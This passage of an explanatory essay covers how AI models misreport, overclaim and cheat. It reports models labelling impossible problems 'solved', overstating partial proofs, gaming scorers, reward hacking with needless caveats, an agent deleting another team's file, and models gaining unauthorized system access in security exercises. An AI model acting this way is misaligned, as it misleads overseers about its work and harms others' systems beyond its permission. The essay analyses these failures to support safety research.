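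OpenAI had also thought that the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and analysis by outside mathematicians. So at least one wrong proof got past the company's own review.

Five correct proofs in ten is a good rate even when checking is slow. If each proof took an expert a week to check, finding a correct one would take two weeks on average, compared with 20 weeks for the ideas with a 5% chance of success. But the figure isn't the model's success rate when it works alone, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. OpenAI called the process a "fast sprint", less clean than a controlled evaluation.

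### Reporting an impossible problem as solved

Checking gets harder when a model misreports what it has done. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

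One problem concerns a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts that end 2.84 mm below its starting position. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, calculated the lift and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

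Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the correction, but software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 replies, the structured part of the answer also left the correction out.

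Eight of the 11 came from the beam problem, where a faulty gauge is a reasonable guess. A researcher may want a model to correct a bad assumption, so the label is at fault here. "Cannot solve" is also a poor description when the model has just solved a sensible version of the problem.

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Each cell gives the result with the original wording and then with the new one:

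| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new wording, three models rejected far more problems, but three models also solved fewer valid ones. Rejecting valid problems explains only part of that drop. Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer valid problems but rejected none, so its extra failures were wrong or unusable answers. The numbers are small and vary between runs. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed problems in this run, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs.

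The study doesn't establish why the models reported success. Yang and Wang mention two explanations from earlier research, but their experiment tested neither. One is that scoring that counts only correct answers favors answering over abstaining. The other is that models tend to comply with requests they know are mistaken.

Rewarding expressions of doubt can also cause problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that one of the company's models exploited a reward intended to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and a related habit. A caveat on every claim doesn't help a reader choose what to check. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because unnecessary doubt lowers the score.

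### Partial results and faulty checks

A model can make real progress on an unsolved problem without finishing, and the incentive to overstate the result is stronger. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. The instructions called for a solution that separated proven results from conditional ones, guesses and remaining gaps. Four models judged each of the 574 submissions.

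The judges considered few problems solved, but 58% of the completed reviews credited a submission with partial progress that went beyond an easy special case. For example, one problem was to determine whether the error in a standard estimate shrinks to zero as a network becomes more densely connected, no matter how many points the network has. Qwen3.8-Max proved this only when the number of points was within a limit that depended on the density. GPT-6 Astra found a bound that doesn't depend on the number of points, and all four judges accepted its solution.

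A partial result is useful if its author states its limits. The judges also recorded overclaiming, or claiming more completeness, generality or verification than the argument supports. Typical cases were treating a conditional result as unconditional, or extending a check of finitely many cases to infinitely many. The ranges below cover the four judges and exclude reviews that reached no verdict on overclaiming.

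| Model | Judged solved, average | Overclaimed, range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 0–10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 4–9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% | 20–74% |
| Kimi-K3 | 6.1% | 40–73% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.5% | 16–72% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7% | 31–93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.4% | 37–100% |

GPT-6 Astra solved the most problems and was also among the least likely to overclaim. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about as many as Qwen3.8-Max but overclaimed far less. A model can therefore attempt very hard problems and still describe its results accurately. The table can't show which part of training caused these differences, since the models vary in too many ways.

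The judges are a weak point. They disagreed about seven of the 15 GPT-6 Astra submissions that at least one of them considered solved. As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more solutions from the two OpenAI models than any other judge did, and fewer from the other five models. That could reflect bias toward its own family or a better ability to find real errors. Li and colleagues say that human experts still need to review the solutions, and that agreement among the judges doesn't establish how often they are wrong, because they may make the same mistakes.

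A solver and its check can share an error too. In a problem about counting certain patterns on one-sided surfaces, Kimi-K3 wrote one program to compute the count and another to verify it by brute force. Both programs used the same incorrect convention, so they agreed on a wrong answer, and only an independent mathematical identity exposed the mistake. Separate agents that look for flaws, like those OpenAI requested in its cycle double cover prompt, are most useful when they don't share the solver's assumptions.

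### Bold ideas and reckless acts

A proposal that is very unlikely to work can still be safe, because people can reject it before anyone acts on it. They don't get that chance when an agent acts recklessly, so the act can do damage even if the agent was nearly certain it would work.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion was a conventional solution and likely to work, but if the agent had proposed it first, someone could have rejected it in a few seconds.

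The test comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. These are some of the results, including several that Faisal reports:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
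|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be chance. Gray Swan doesn't measure how willing these models are to propose unusual ideas, but the low rates at the top are some evidence that a very capable model doesn't have to cheat often.

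Outside a test, the consequences can be more serious. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and some of them tried to stop. In later simulations, two newer models took harmful actions much less often than the worst of these models, but still often enough to concern the company.

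### Do the same rewards cause both?

There is good evidence that some training rewards can make a model reckless. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. The resulting model tried hard to get high scores and was willing to take potentially harmful actions to do so. In security simulations, it misbehaved more than the model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic also reports that tasks that allow cheating, or that nobody can complete honestly, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

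Impossible tasks are a problem because no honest attempt can earn a reward. Suppose a model attempts such a task 16 times, failing honestly 15 times and fooling the checker once. Only the cheating attempt scores above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces only cheating.

Very hard problems carry a milder form of the same risk. If 1% of attempts fool the checker and 80% solve the problem honestly, cheating accounts for about 1% of the total reward. If only 1% solve it honestly, cheating accounts for half. A developer who trains a model on harder problems to encourage new ideas therefore needs a checker that is harder to fool.

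An error penalty doesn't solve this, because the checker counts an undetected cheat as a correct answer. The penalty also lowers the score for an honest failure. Letting the model abstain gives it an honest way to avoid the penalty, although the cheat still scores higher. Anthropic advises companies that test its models to confirm beforehand that every task has a solution, which nobody can do for an open research problem.

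Ordinary performance scores may not reveal the damage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models often learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks, sometimes while their scores on standard measures stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. AISI, the British government's AI testing body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability tests.

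Rewards probably don't explain everything. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning in its models, and it did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. Anthropic suspects that cheating learned in training is the main reason some models cross boundaries more often than others, but has not confirmed this.

All of this evidence concerns rewards for passing a check by any means, which encourage bold attempts when the check is sound and cheating when it isn't. No published experiment appears to have raised the reward for novel proposals, kept the checks sound, and then measured whether the model became more reckless.

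OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods and used it to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. During limited internal use, the same model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the persistence that lets such a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

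Longer tasks could increase the risk even if the model's disposition stayed the same. If each step carried an independent 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, a 20-step task would have a 2% chance of at least one, and a 1,000-step task would have a 63% chance. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and strengthened both the model and its safeguards. It then restored limited access, with monitoring that covers the model's work from start to finish.
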